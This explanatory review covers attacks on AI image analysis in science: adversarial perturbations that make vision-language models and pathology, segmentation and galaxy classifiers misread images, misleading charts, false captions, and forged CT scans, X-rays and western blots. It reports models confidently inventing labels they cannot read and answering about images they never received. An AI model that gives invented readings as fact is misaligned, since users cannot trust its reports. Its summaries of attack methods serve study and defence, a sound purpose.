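In the paper's headline range of 22–100%, the low figure is Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the portraits and the high figure comes from a test with explicit images. In that test, the team perturbed nude pictures towards dolls or teddy bears and asked three image-generating models for cartoon versions. The models had refused all the originals but accepted 70% to 100% of the perturbed pictures, depending on the model and the target.

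The photograph test is the weakest of the three as evidence of false perception, because a perturbed photograph has been altered and a model that detects the noise could have good reason to label it fake. When the team showed models an original and its perturbed copy and asked which had been manipulated, all of them picked the perturbed copy because of the noise. The results table has no control, such as the same photographs perturbed towards something neutral. The portraits avoid this problem because noise alone might stop a model from recognising Beyoncé, but it wouldn't make it output "Taylor Swift". Grok 4.2 gave the attacker's chosen name in more than half of the pairings.

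The last two columns show that it's much easier to keep a model from reading an image correctly than to make it give a particular wrong answer. Still, Zhang and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound, since a real attacker could try many variants in private and release only one that works. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, and no published retest appears to cover them.

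### Why training a model to behave well doesn't help

This kind of perturbation contains no instruction for a model to distrust. Zhang and colleagues describe an imaginary attacker who can secretly swap the picture before the model receives it. If a user uploads a photograph of a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, and the model receives one of an edible oyster mushroom, an honest and careful model will answer that the mushroom is edible. A perturbation makes that swap imperfectly, and Grok did describe the death cap in a perturbed photograph as safe to eat. Training the model to be more honest wouldn't have changed its answer, which was already an honest description of what it perceived.

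Refusals also offer little protection. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to name the man pictured in a perturbed screenshot of an article about a drug arrest. But when the team gave them a perturbed article about the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models named Elon Musk every time. The refusals probably depended on the article's subject, and when the two models did answer, they were as wrong as the other models.

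Because the attack works like swapping one picture for another, it can only produce answers the model would give to some other, unaltered picture. It can't make a model with web access announce a famous person's death, since no unaltered photograph would lead the model to say that. A long answer can also reveal the swap. Grok recommended a worn-out pair of shoes and mentioned their Air Jordan styling, although the shoes had no brand. Shorter answers leave out such clues, and automated image analysis usually keeps only a label or a number.

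### From photographs to research images

None of the pictures in the Zurich study was a blot, a micrograph or a chart. The closest evidence comes from its pictures with a lot of text, which were harder to attack. To make models misidentify a box of medicine, the team had to raise the limit on pixel changes from 8/255 to 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range. At that strength, five of six models labeled a drug that causes birth defects as safe in pregnancy in all five attempts. With screenshots of news articles, perturbing only the photograph failed on every model. Perturbing the whole screenshot worked, unless the user asked what the article said about the person.

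Many research figures are full of text, so they may be harder to attack than a holiday photograph. But the protection depends on whether the text contains the information the model needs. An article's headline names the person in the photograph, so a model that reads it has the answer. The labels on a blot identify the lanes and the antibody but rarely give the strength of each band, so a model could read every label correctly and still misjudge the bands. Micrographs and scans often have no text except a scale bar, which makes them more like the pictures that the team attacked at 8/255.

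A second difference, which may matter more, is that the successful attacks swapped one category for another, such as a death cap for an oyster mushroom, rather than changing a quantity. To make a model read a threefold increase as sixfold, an attacker has to imitate a picture that differs from the original only in the darkness of one band. A general-purpose encoder may hardly distinguish the two pictures, and some models in the tests by Lau and colleagues missed a small difference between lanes without any attack. So it's probably easier to make a model call diseased tissue healthy than report a chosen number, but nobody seems to have tested this on research images. An agent that measures the bands with ordinary code is protected by averaging, which limits how much tiny pixel changes can alter the result.

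Whether a person would notice the changes depends on the picture as well as the limit. Zhang and colleagues concede that changes of 4/255 or 8/255 can be apparent in high-resolution images. In the portrait test, targeted attacks almost never succeeded at a limit of 4/255, so they mostly needed changes that an attentive viewer might catch. Noise is much harder to see in stained tissue. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) asked people to spot perturbed tissue images in a blinded test. The average detection threshold was 0.13 or 0.19, depending on the model under attack, which is 33 or 48 grey levels if pixel values are on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Noise would presumably be much easier to see in a blot with a smooth grey background.

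### Programs that classify tissue

Pathology has the strongest evidence about specialised programs. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained two kinds of network to sort kidney cancers into three types and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. One was a ResNet, a convolutional network, which builds up its reading from small neighbouring areas. The other was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them all to each other. Both networks started with an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Altering the images at the strongest of the three main settings, ε = 0.0015, lowered the ResNet's score to 0.429 and the transformer's only to 0.827. On gastric cancer, the convolutional network fell from 0.782 to 0.000, so it ranked essentially every case the wrong way round.

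The team concluded that pathology should rely on transformers, but the transformer's advantage shrank as the change to the image grew. On 450 sample tiles, projected gradient descent had an attack success rate of 14% against the transformer and 50% against the ResNet at ε = 0.0015. At ε = 0.1, the rates were 61% and 64%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is less than half a grey level, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round it away. To use a change that small, an attacker would have to alter the pixels after the software had opened the file.

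More recent work used changes of about that larger size, and transformers did badly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked foundation models, which are large networks that learn from huge collections of slides and then supply the encoder for many smaller tools. They added one fixed pattern to every image, with changes limited to 20 grey levels, instead of computing a new change for each image. They computed the pattern on one model, UNI2-h, from 900 images in about 13 minutes on one graphics card. The task was to sort images into categories such as fat, muscle and tumour.

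| Program | Connection to UNI2-h | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | The pattern's source | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | Separate transformer | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-Gigapath | Separate transformer | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| CONCH | Separate vision-language model | 95.6% | 78.9% |
| KimiaNet | Convolutional network, other dataset | 92.8% | 46.9% |
| CSCO | Convolutional network, other dataset | 83.1% | 20.0% |

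Guessing among nine tissue categories would give about 11% accuracy, so UNI2-h had lost almost all its ability to tell them apart. Random noise with the same limit of 20 levels had a negligible effect on all the foundation models, as the weighted sum would suggest. The pattern worked because of its structure, which often looked like scattered cell nuclei. This is probably because every pathology model learns to respond to nuclei, which may also be a large part of why the pattern transferred between models.

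The effect was weaker on a complete assistant. SlideChat is a vision-language model that answers questions about whole slides. When the team used a pattern computed on SlideChat's own encoder, average accuracy across the clinical questions fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell more on some questions, such as whether a tumour carried the oestrogen receptor, where it dropped from 79.3% to 60.6%.

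Wang and colleagues' pattern scrambles the encoder's output without steering models towards a chosen wrong answer, and different models make different mistakes. If someone put it on every slide in a study, it would probably add noise, which usually hides a real effect. A false finding would be more likely if only one group's slides carried the pattern, because the software's output would then differ between groups even if the tissue was the same. The researchers suggest that a saboteur could build such a pattern into glass slides or cover slips, but they did not test this. Manipulating a whole dataset towards a chosen result is a different attack, and it doesn't need a neural network.

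Small changes can also reduce accuracy in medical imaging outside pathology. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests in which a change of 0.004, about one grey level, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. These figures are second-hand and don't include the accuracy before the attack, so they are better evidence that the weakness is common than of its size.

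### Programs that outline cells

No one appears to have published an attack on Cellpose or StarDist. Wang and colleagues list cell counting and segmentation among the tasks that still need testing. The *NeuronAlg* paper, which presents a tool for outlining cells in fluorescence images, gives adversarial attacks as a reason to avoid conventional neural networks, but its example is a network for self-driving cars.

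Indirect evidence suggests that cell-outlining programs would be vulnerable. *Robust SAM* (2025) found that perturbations significantly degrade the outlines that SAM draws, and Cellpose-SAM, a 2025 version of Cellpose, uses SAM's image encoder. Perturbations computed on the public SAM have transferred to other models adapted from it. Existing tests may also understate this vulnerability. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) used a more varied set of strong attacks on well-known segmentation models designed to resist perturbations, and found most of them far more sensitive than earlier papers had.

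The closest direct test used ultrasound. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) trained a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, to outline lumps in the thyroid. Their attack, which had no access to the network's weights, added noise resembling the natural speckle of ultrasound near the edge of the outline, checked the new outline, and repeated this with up to 500 queries per image. They measured the effect with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the radiologist's, divided by the sum of the two areas. Over 31 test images, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.47. A generic attack with the same number of queries lowered it only to 0.75.

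These changes weren't small. Some pixels changed in brightness by as much as 27% of the full range, although the image as a whole still looked similar. The attack also judged each attempt against the radiologist's correct outline, which a real attacker might not have.

Under attack, the outlines covered 52% of the true lump on average, and 58% of the area inside them was lump. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that the total outlined area was about 90% of the true area, compared with 94% before the attack. The outlines were roughly the right size but in the wrong place, although these are averages and the damage to individual images varied a lot. If cell programs failed in the same way, a study might report a believable average cell size while measuring fluorescence partly outside the cells.

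### Galaxies and single pixels

Astronomers have studied an extreme case in which only one pixel changes, but can change by any amount. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) used this attack to imitate cosmic rays, dead camera pixels and compression errors rather than sabotage. They trained a network to sort simulated galaxies into spiral, elliptical and merging, then searched each image for a pixel change that would push it into a chosen wrong class. The search succeeded on 136 of 150 images, both for the ordinary network and for a version trained to cope with noisy data.

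*E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2023) found nearly the opposite. Its one-pixel search misled an ordinary convolutional network on only 3.60% of 3,542 test images, and the best of its specially designed networks on 1.75%. Both studies used the same general type of search, so the difference probably comes from the networks and the images. The network in the first study classified only 72% of unaltered images correctly, so many of its decisions may have been close enough for one pixel to change. Whatever the cause, a vulnerability measured on one galaxy classifier is weak evidence about another.

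An accidental error is also much less dangerous than the search makes it look, because the search tries many pixels and keeps the worst, whereas a cosmic ray hits one at random. But ordinary noise lowered the same network's accuracy from 72% to 43% when Ćiprijanović and colleagues gave it images with the noise of one year of telescope observations instead of ten. An astronomer whose classifier suddenly finds far more merging galaxies should therefore check the exposure time before suspecting tampering.

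## What do models do when a figure is unreadable, its caption false or its chart misleading?

Models usually answer as if nothing were wrong. The best models of early 2026 caught most false captions, but nearly every model made up readings of text too blurred to read, and even newer models were often misled by charts with distorted axes. Anyone can blur a label, mistype a caption or start an axis at 90, deliberately or by accident, while computing an adversarial perturbation takes some expertise.

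### Made-up labels

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, built the test set SciFigBench from 250 bar, line and pie charts in 187 papers, mostly on language technology and machine learning. They ran eight models on it between March and May 2026. In one test they blurred one piece of text that couldn't be inferred from the rest of the chart, then asked the model what the text said, without hinting that anything was wrong. In one chart, the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category not in the chart.

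Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71% of the 228 cases, GPT-5.2 in 8%, and no other model in more than 19%. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases. The paper contrasts that 96% with Gemini's 71%, but the two figures measure different things. A reply can count as both a specific answer and an admission of uncertainty (for example, "the label is obscured but appears to be X"), which is why GPT-5.2's two figures add up to more than 100%. When models guessed, they were right only 5% to 14% of the time.

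Models can sometimes guess unreadable text correctly. In a second version of the test, the researchers used 215 of the same 250 charts but blurred text that a reader could work out, such as one number on an evenly spaced axis. Gemini's answers were right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2's 59%. But someone reading the results in a spreadsheet couldn't tell which entries the model had inferred from the chart and which it had made up.

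GPT-5.2 mentioned that the blurred element was illegible more often when describing the whole chart (23%) than when answering a question about that element (8%). Oamen and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training models to be helpful pushes them to answer direct questions. Automated analysis consists largely of such questions, each with a field to fill.

Some models answer as if they had seen an image when they received none, which *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls a "mirage". In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three open models never refused to answer questions about missing images. Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions, which is a concern for anyone who wants a model to count cells. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of questions without their image. This is poor evidence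 of caution, because it also returned nothing for 38% of questions when the image was there, and the test cut off long answers.

Models also overlook missing parts of otherwise clear images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on images with an essential part edited out, and four noticed the absence in fewer than half the cases.

### False premises and false captions

SciFigBench also measures what its designers call resistance. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote three questions for each of the 250 charts. One mentioned something that isn't in the chart, such as error bars. Another included a wrong value, usually off by 20% to 30%. The third asked for something the chart can't provide, such as a p-value. GPT-4o then gave each answer 1 for rejecting the false premise or admitting the limit, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for going along with the question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, 0.75 and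 0.92 on the three types of question, for an average resistance score of 0.81. Because hedging earns half credit, that score isn't the share of questions it answered correctly.

For the caption test, GPT-4o rewrote the captions of 100 charts so that about 70% of each stayed true and two or three claims were false, for example a value 20% to 40% off or a swapped comparison. Models received each chart with its false caption and described what they saw. The score is the share of false claims on which the description followed the picture. It leaves out claims that the description didn't mention, so a short description can avoid being tested on them. A description that follows the picture on one false claim, follows the caption on another and skips a third scores 0.5.

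| Model | Description quality (0–100) | Admitted that a blurred label was unclear | Resistance to false premises (0–1) | Resistance to false captions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 19% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 80.8 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 78.9 | 7% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 74.4 | 7% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
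| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 8% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

A false caption misled the two best models on about one claim in nine, and Phi-4 on nearly all of them. The two best models could read these charts well, and many charts have a printed scale to check a caption against. Blots have no such scale, and the best models in the tests by Lau and colleagues got under a third of the blot questions right, so a false caption would probably mislead models more often on blots. Nobody has run this test on blots or micrographs.

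GPT-5.2 resisted most false premises but almost never reported that it couldn't read a label, and the prompts may explain part of this difference. The prompt for the false-premise questions told models to say clearly if a question asked about something that wasn't in the figure, while the prompt for the blurred-label questions gave no such instruction. Repeating the blur test with the same instruction would show how much of the 96% is due to the prompt rather than the model.

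### Why good descriptions didn't predict honest answers

GPT-5.2 wrote slightly better descriptions than Gemini but invented far more. The formula for description quality helps to explain how that can happen:

quality = 100 − 100 × P / (5 × N)

N is the number of items on a checklist for that kind of chart, and P is the sum of the penalties. A serious error adds 5 points to P, as does an important omission. The checklist for bar charts has 14 items, so a description that is perfect except for one invented label scores 100 − 100 × 5/70 = 92.9, more than GPT-5.2's average. A description that omits the label gets the same score, so the formula gives a model no credit for leaving out something it can't read instead of making it up.

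Invented content often doesn't lower a description's score, because the grader misses it. Human annotators found invented content in 30 of 120 descriptions, and GPT-4o flagged only two of those 30. False captions didn't always lower scores either. Phi-4 followed them on 95% of the claims it addressed, yet its descriptions scored higher with them (61.7) than with no caption (59.5), presumably because the true parts of the captions filled gaps in the descriptions.

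Still, the paper's claim that "quality does not predict behaviour" is too strong. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between description quality and the behaviour scores was between 0.83 and 0.95, because weak models did badly at everything. Quality did not predict behaviour for the top two models, the ones a laboratory would most likely choose between. Only one of the eight models often admitted uncertainty, so it is hard to draw a general rule.

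Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o wrote the false premises and false captions, proposed which labels to blur, and graded the results. Human annotators reviewed the questions and captions and confirmed each blurred label. The researchers also had Mistral Large 3 write new probes for 50 of the charts. With these, GPT-5.2's resistance rose from 0.80 to 0.86 and Gemini's fell from 0.93 to 0.91, so the results don't seem to depend much on which model wrote them.

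The grading had less support. Three annotators scored 120 descriptions from four models, not including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They agreed closely with each other, but GPT-4o scored the same descriptions 15 points lower on average, which makes the 1.4-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini look small. This check didn't cover the verdicts on blurred labels that produced the 96% and 71% figures. Those figures are probably about right, because deciding whether a reply admits that a label is unclear is much easier than grading a whole description.

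### Charts that mislead without a false number

Suppose a treatment raises a measurement from 100 to 115. If a bar chart's axis starts at zero, the second bar is 15% taller than the first. If the axis starts at 90, the bars are 10 and 25 units tall, so the second looks two and a half times as big. The axis numbers are still correct, so a reader who uses them gets the right answer, but one who compares only the bar heights overestimates the effect.

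Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, drew 800 charts in two versions each, one fair and one misleading, from the same data. They asked ten models the same neutral question about both versions, with seven ordered answers to choose from. Their Deception Score is the average extra error that the misleading version causes. If the right answer is option 3 and a model picks 4 for the fair chart and 6 for the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so the extra error for that pair is 2. Subtracting the fair chart's error matters because models misread ordinary charts too.

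Upside-down axes misled the models most, with scores of about 2 or more for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.18) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.39). For truncated axes, the score was 0.38 for GPT-4o and about zero for both Gemini models. Some charts scaled a bubble's radius to the data instead of its area, so doubling a value quadrupled the bubble's area. GPT-4o scored 0.46 on those and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.19. Stretching or squashing a line chart had little effect on most models.

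Models and people misread different charts. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024. They answered 26.4% of questions about misleading charts correctly, compared with 25.6% for guessing. On charts that show values as areas, the models answered 7.4% correctly, while people in an earlier study answered 91.5% correctly. On charts with two different vertical axes, the models did better than people, at 35.5% to 16.1%. So an author who finds a chart easy to read can't assume that software will read it correctly.

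Newer models still have this problem. In October 2026, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, gave thirteen models 140 office-style tasks. Each model had to open a dashboard, read a chart and choose an option on a form. Replacing only the chart with a misleading version cut the average success rate from 77.4% to 43.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 83.6% to 51.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 85.0% to 54.3%. These two did best on the misleading charts, so there has been some progress, but they still failed nearly half the time.

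In 689 cases, a model got the task right with the fair chart and wrong with the misleading one. In 616 of them (89%), it chose the option that the distortion suggested, although it could also have chosen an irrelevant wrong option. A distorted chart, unlike a perturbation, pushes the model towards a particular answer without any calculation, which makes it more useful to someone who wants a specific finding.

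Li and colleagues selected charts that could lead to a wrong decision from earlier researchers' collections of misleading charts, so the 43.2% result doesn't estimate how models do on charts in general. None of the tasks used figures from scientific papers. People also make mistakes with misleading charts. In an experiment with 48 participants, *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) found that those who saw misleading charts answered 71.9% of questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for those who saw fair ones. Language models chose and applied the distortions, so making such a chart doesn't take design skill.

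### Which protections help

| Protection | Models tested | Misleading charts | Fair charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning in the prompt (Li and colleagues) | Six commercial models | 40.8% → 45.6% correct | Not tested |
| Written procedure for checking charts (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 40.7% → 42.9% correct | 80.0% → 82.9% correct |
| Extract the chart's structure, then answer from that and the image (Mahbub and colleagues) | Ten models | Deception Score fell for eight, rose for two | Not reported separately |
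| Extract a data table, then answer from the table alone (Tonglet and colleagues) | Three small open models | Up 15.4 to 19.6 points | Down by as much as 8.5 points |
| Extract a data table, redraw the chart, then answer (Tonglet and colleagues) | Three small open models | Smaller gains, significant for two | No significant loss |
| Extra training on misleading charts (Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Up 11.7 to 48.8 points by type of distortion, on charts from the training source | Down 10.9 to 23.9 points |

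Warnings did little, perhaps partly because noticing a distortion isn't enough to correct for it. Mahbub and colleagues found that in some answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded that an axis was upside down and then described the trend as if it weren't. *MM-SystemOneBias* found the same pattern with false text. In a small pilot, *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (Panda, 2026) found that when the prompt didn't mention errors, an agent often rated charts with manipulated axes or distorted proportions as fairly readable.

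Extracting the chart's numbers into a table first works better because a table has no axis to truncate or turn upside down. But any misread number carries over into the answer, which caused the losses on fair charts. A table also can't restore data that an author left out, and cherry-picked charts were among the hardest for the models that Tonglet and colleagues tested (10.5% correct). The extra training helped mainly on charts like those in the training set. On one of two outside collections, the model got worse at nearly every kind of misleading chart.

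Researchers who have the original data can avoid the issue by giving the software the data instead of the chart, but people who collect results from published papers often have only the figure.

### A bias towards "supported"

Collecting results from papers also involves checking that each figure shows what the text claims. For *MuSciClaims*, Lal, Bandham and colleagues (2025) took 505 claims from papers in *Nature Physics*, *Cell* and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*, each with the figure that supports it. They altered every claim by hand so that the figure contradicted it, for example by changing "suppresses" to "enhances", and paired each original claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper. This made 1,515 items, split evenly between "supported", "contradicted" and "neutral".

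They scored twelve models with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the label "supported", precision is the share of the model's "supported" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly supported claims that it labels "supported". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here averaged over the three labels. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both from April 2025, did best with 0.72. Most of the others scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

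The errors lean towards accepting claims that the figure doesn't support. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, it labelled 93% of the supported claims "supported", but only 43% of its "supported" verdicts were right. That works out to wrongly accepting about 620 of the 1,010 unsupported claims, or 62%. The same calculation gives about 26% for o4-mini. On the biology papers, GPT-4o gave a claim and its altered version different verdicts in at most 30% of pairs for every type of alteration.

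The models seem to rely heavily on the caption. On the biology claims, GPT-4o scored 0.50 with only the caption and 0.52 with both the caption and the figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more from the figure, rising from 0.58 to 0.68. The models also had trouble finding the right panel in a large figure and did better when the researchers gave them only that panel. All twelve models are now at least a generation old, so current ones may well score higher, although newer models still struggle with laboratory images.

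Suppose a team uses a model to extract 1,000 findings from papers and check each one against its figure, and 50 don't match. A tool that always answers "supported" would be right 95% of the time and catch none of the 50. At their benchmark rates, o4-mini would miss about 13 of them and GPT-4o about 31. o4-mini would also flag about 150 of the 950 findings that do match, so most of its warnings would be false and the team might stop reading them.

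The mistakes that get through repeat claims as the paper's text states them, so they don't average out over many papers as random noise would. Where authors overstate their results, the dataset overstates them too, and it records that software checked the figure. A more accurate checker would catch more of these mistakes, but not those based on forged figures, because a forged figure does support the false claim.

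## Can people or software tell a forged scientific image from a real one?

A forged scientific image is one altered or generated to show a result that nobody observed. If the forger is careful, people and software usually can't tell it from a real one. In a 2026 test, experienced biomedical researchers did no better than guessing at picking out forged images, and the best of three commercial detectors did only moderately well.

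### Cancers added to CT scans, and removed from them

In *CT-GAN*, which later work keeps citing, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built a system that cuts a small cube out of a patient's lung scan, has a neural network redraw the middle of it and pastes it back. The rest of the scan is left unchanged. A network trained on large nodules of the kind that suggest cancer drew a cancer, and one trained on tiny benign nodules drew tissue that looked healthy. The paper lists falsifying research and sabotaging someone else's among the possible motives.

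Three radiologists and a screening program that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition read 80 scans, of which 30 had cancers added, 30 had cancers removed and 20 were untouched. Nobody told the radiologists about the manipulation. On the untouched scans, the radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings and the program made none. The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. The paper's introduction and results section give different figures for how often the forgeries worked.

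| Forgery | Introduction | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added, readers not warned | 99% | 99.2% |
| Cancer removed, readers not warned | 94% | 95.8% |
| Cancer added, readers warned | 60% | 70% |
| Cancer removed, readers warned | 87% | 90% |

The higher figures would make sense if the researchers counted the program as a fourth reader and it failed on every forgery. In the second trial, for example, the radiologists failed in 9 of 15 readings (60%), and adding five failures by the program makes 14 of 20 (70%). The lower figures are therefore the better guide to how the radiologists performed.

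Even those figures are a little too high for removals. The paper also counts results by patient, and radiologists still found cancer in 9 of 90 readings of patients whose cancers had been removed from the scans, so the success rate is 90%, not 94%. The program found cancer in 4 of 30 such patients, so the claim that the forgeries fooled it every time is wrong. It diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had one added.

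These corrections don't change the main result, which is that the program read the forged scans as competently as the real ones.

Warning the radiologists helped them spot added cancers but also made them doubt real ones. In a side experiment, one of them looked at ten scans with a ready-made tumour pasted in and ten with real tumours. The radiologist caught all ten crude forgeries but also called three of the real tumours fake.

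### From a custom network to a text prompt

Researchers responded mainly by building larger collections of forgeries to train detectors. *M3Dsynth* (2023) has over 8,000 manipulated lung scans from three generators. *MedForge* (2026) has 30,000 real images (X-rays, brain scans and eye photographs), 30,000 with lesions added and 30,000 with lesions removed. *CTForensics* (2026) has 75,990 CT images and covers ten generators, so researchers can test detectors on generators absent from the training data. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that its specialised detector beat human experts on several kinds of medical image.

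Forging a medical image no longer requires a custom network. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the findings from 320 real radiology reports to prompt two general-purpose models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, for matching chest X-rays. Four radiologists then judged the generated images and the 320 real ones without knowing how many were fake.

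Sensitivity is the share of forged images that a reader flags. Specificity is the share of authentic images that the reader does not flag, so the false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 45.0% and a specificity of 92.4%, which means they missed 55.0% of the forged images and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the authentic ones.

The models made half the fakes from text alone and the other half from text plus a normal X-ray of a person of the same sex and similar age. The radiologists caught 56.1% of the text-only fakes and 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. The lower rate is probably closer to the situation in research, because someone falsifying an experiment usually has a real image to start from.

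Radiologists who aren't looking for fakes notice even less. AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a 'deepfake' x-ray?* describes an earlier study in the journal *Radiology*, led by Mickael Tordjman, that showed 17 radiologists X-rays from GPT-4o and from RoentGen, a Stanford model. According to JUCM, the *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine*, 41% noticed something unusual before anyone mentioned fakes. Once they knew some images were fake, they identified them with more than 70% accuracy. They read the medical findings in fake and real images about equally well (around 92%), so being good at reading an image evidently doesn't mean noticing that it's fake. The four language models in the study couldn't easily tell either, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

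### Blots and tumours with the result reversed

The closest test to research images comes from Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026). In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, they collected 52 authentic images from 16 published studies, showing either western blots or xenograft tumours (grown under an animal's skin from transplanted cells). On 29 April 2026, they had ChatGPT Images 2.0 alter each image to reverse the result it showed. This took five to ten attempts on average, and the team discarded the failures.

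Twenty-four researchers then judged the 104 images. All had doctorates, more than five years' experience and a record of reviewing papers with such images, but no forensic training. Their average accuracy was 50.5%, with a sensitivity of 38.5% and a specificity of 61.5%. (With equal numbers of forged and real images, accuracy should be the average of those two rates, 50.0%. The paper doesn't explain the half point.)

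A specificity of 61.5% means that the readers flagged 38.5% of the authentic images, the same share as they flagged of the forgeries. On average, they flagged 20 of the 52 images in each group. A flag from one of these readers therefore doesn't make a blot any more likely to be forged. The readers differed much more in how many forgeries they flagged (a standard deviation of 18.9 points) than in accuracy (6.9 points), so some were more suspicious than others without being much better judges.

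The team discarded the failures, so the 50.5% applies only to forgeries that had already satisfied their makers. It doesn't measure how often a single request produces a convincing blot. But a forger would discard the failures too, so the selection makes this a more realistic test of reviewers. The small sample is a bigger weakness. All the images trace back to 16 papers, and Luo and colleagues warn against generalising beyond blots and xenograft images.

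Readers had done better in a study two years earlier. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, showed 816 students eight real and eight generated images of mouse kidney tissue. The 290 who had never seen such images got 54.5% right. The 526 with experience, whom the paper calls experts although they were mainly undergraduates, got 69.3% right, and ten of them made no mistakes. Their sensitivity and specificity were both 69%, so an image they labelled as generated was more likely to be generated than one they labelled as real.

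Undergraduates are unlikely to be better at this than scientists with doctorates, so the images probably explain the gap. The 2024 team used Stable Diffusion, an older generator, and tuned it on only 3 or 15 real images. Participants found the images from the 15-image version harder to recognise as fake. Luo and colleagues had a newer model alter a real image, a method that also made the X-rays harder to catch, and kept only the successful forgeries. The studies also used different kinds of image, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

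### What a detector's score means

Software detectors give each image a score and flag those above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more forgeries but also flags more images from honest authors. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen forged image scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

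Luo and colleagues tested three commercial detectors on their images. AI or Not had an AUC of 0.790 (95% confidence interval 0.695 to 0.885), Is It AI 0.733 and Illuminarty 0.485. An AUC of 0.790 means that AI or Not would score a randomly chosen forged image higher than a randomly chosen real one about four times in five. Editors don't receive images in such pairs, though, and the researchers found no cut-off score that would be safe for routine use.

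In a May press release, the company behind the best detector reported a much better result, with 95% of the X-rays from Tordjman's study classified correctly, including every fake (AI or Not, 2026). Both results could be right, since the fake X-rays came from older generators and aren't blots. A laboratory that wants to know how a detector will do on its blots should give much more weight to the 0.790.

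Cropping an image can also change whether a detector flags it. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 blots that ChatGPT generated in May 2024 and 48 real ones from 2015, all cropped to four lanes. Gosselin then cropped the same blots to two lanes and tested them again, counting any score above 50% as a flag.

| Detector | Four lanes: sensitivity / specificity | Two lanes: sensitivity / specificity |
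|---|---|---|
| Is It AI | 95.8% / 54.2% | 58.3% / 91.7% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% / 87.5% | 4.2% / 91.7% |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% / 41.7% | 20.8% / 83.3% |

Cropping lowered the scores of nearly all the groups of images, real and fake, so fewer images crossed the 50% line for being labeled fake. Is It AI wrongly flagged almost half of the real blots before cropping and missed almost half of the fake ones after it, and its overall accuracy was 75% both times. An author who trims a figure to fit a layout could unintentionally change the result.

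The detector Is It AI had an AUC of 0.90 on Gosselin's four-lane blots and 0.733 in the 2026 test. The lower score may mean that newer forgeries are harder for the detector to catch, but the two tests used different images, and companies update these services without notice.

### Why most flagged images would be authentic

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, which would beat all three of Gosselin's detectors on accuracy, and suppose that 2% of the images a journal receives are forged. Out of 10,000 images, 200 are forged, and the detector flags 160 of them. It also flags 20% of the 9,800 authentic images, which is 1,960. Of the 2,120 flagged images, 160 are forged, or about 7.5%. In general, with p as the share of images that are forged:

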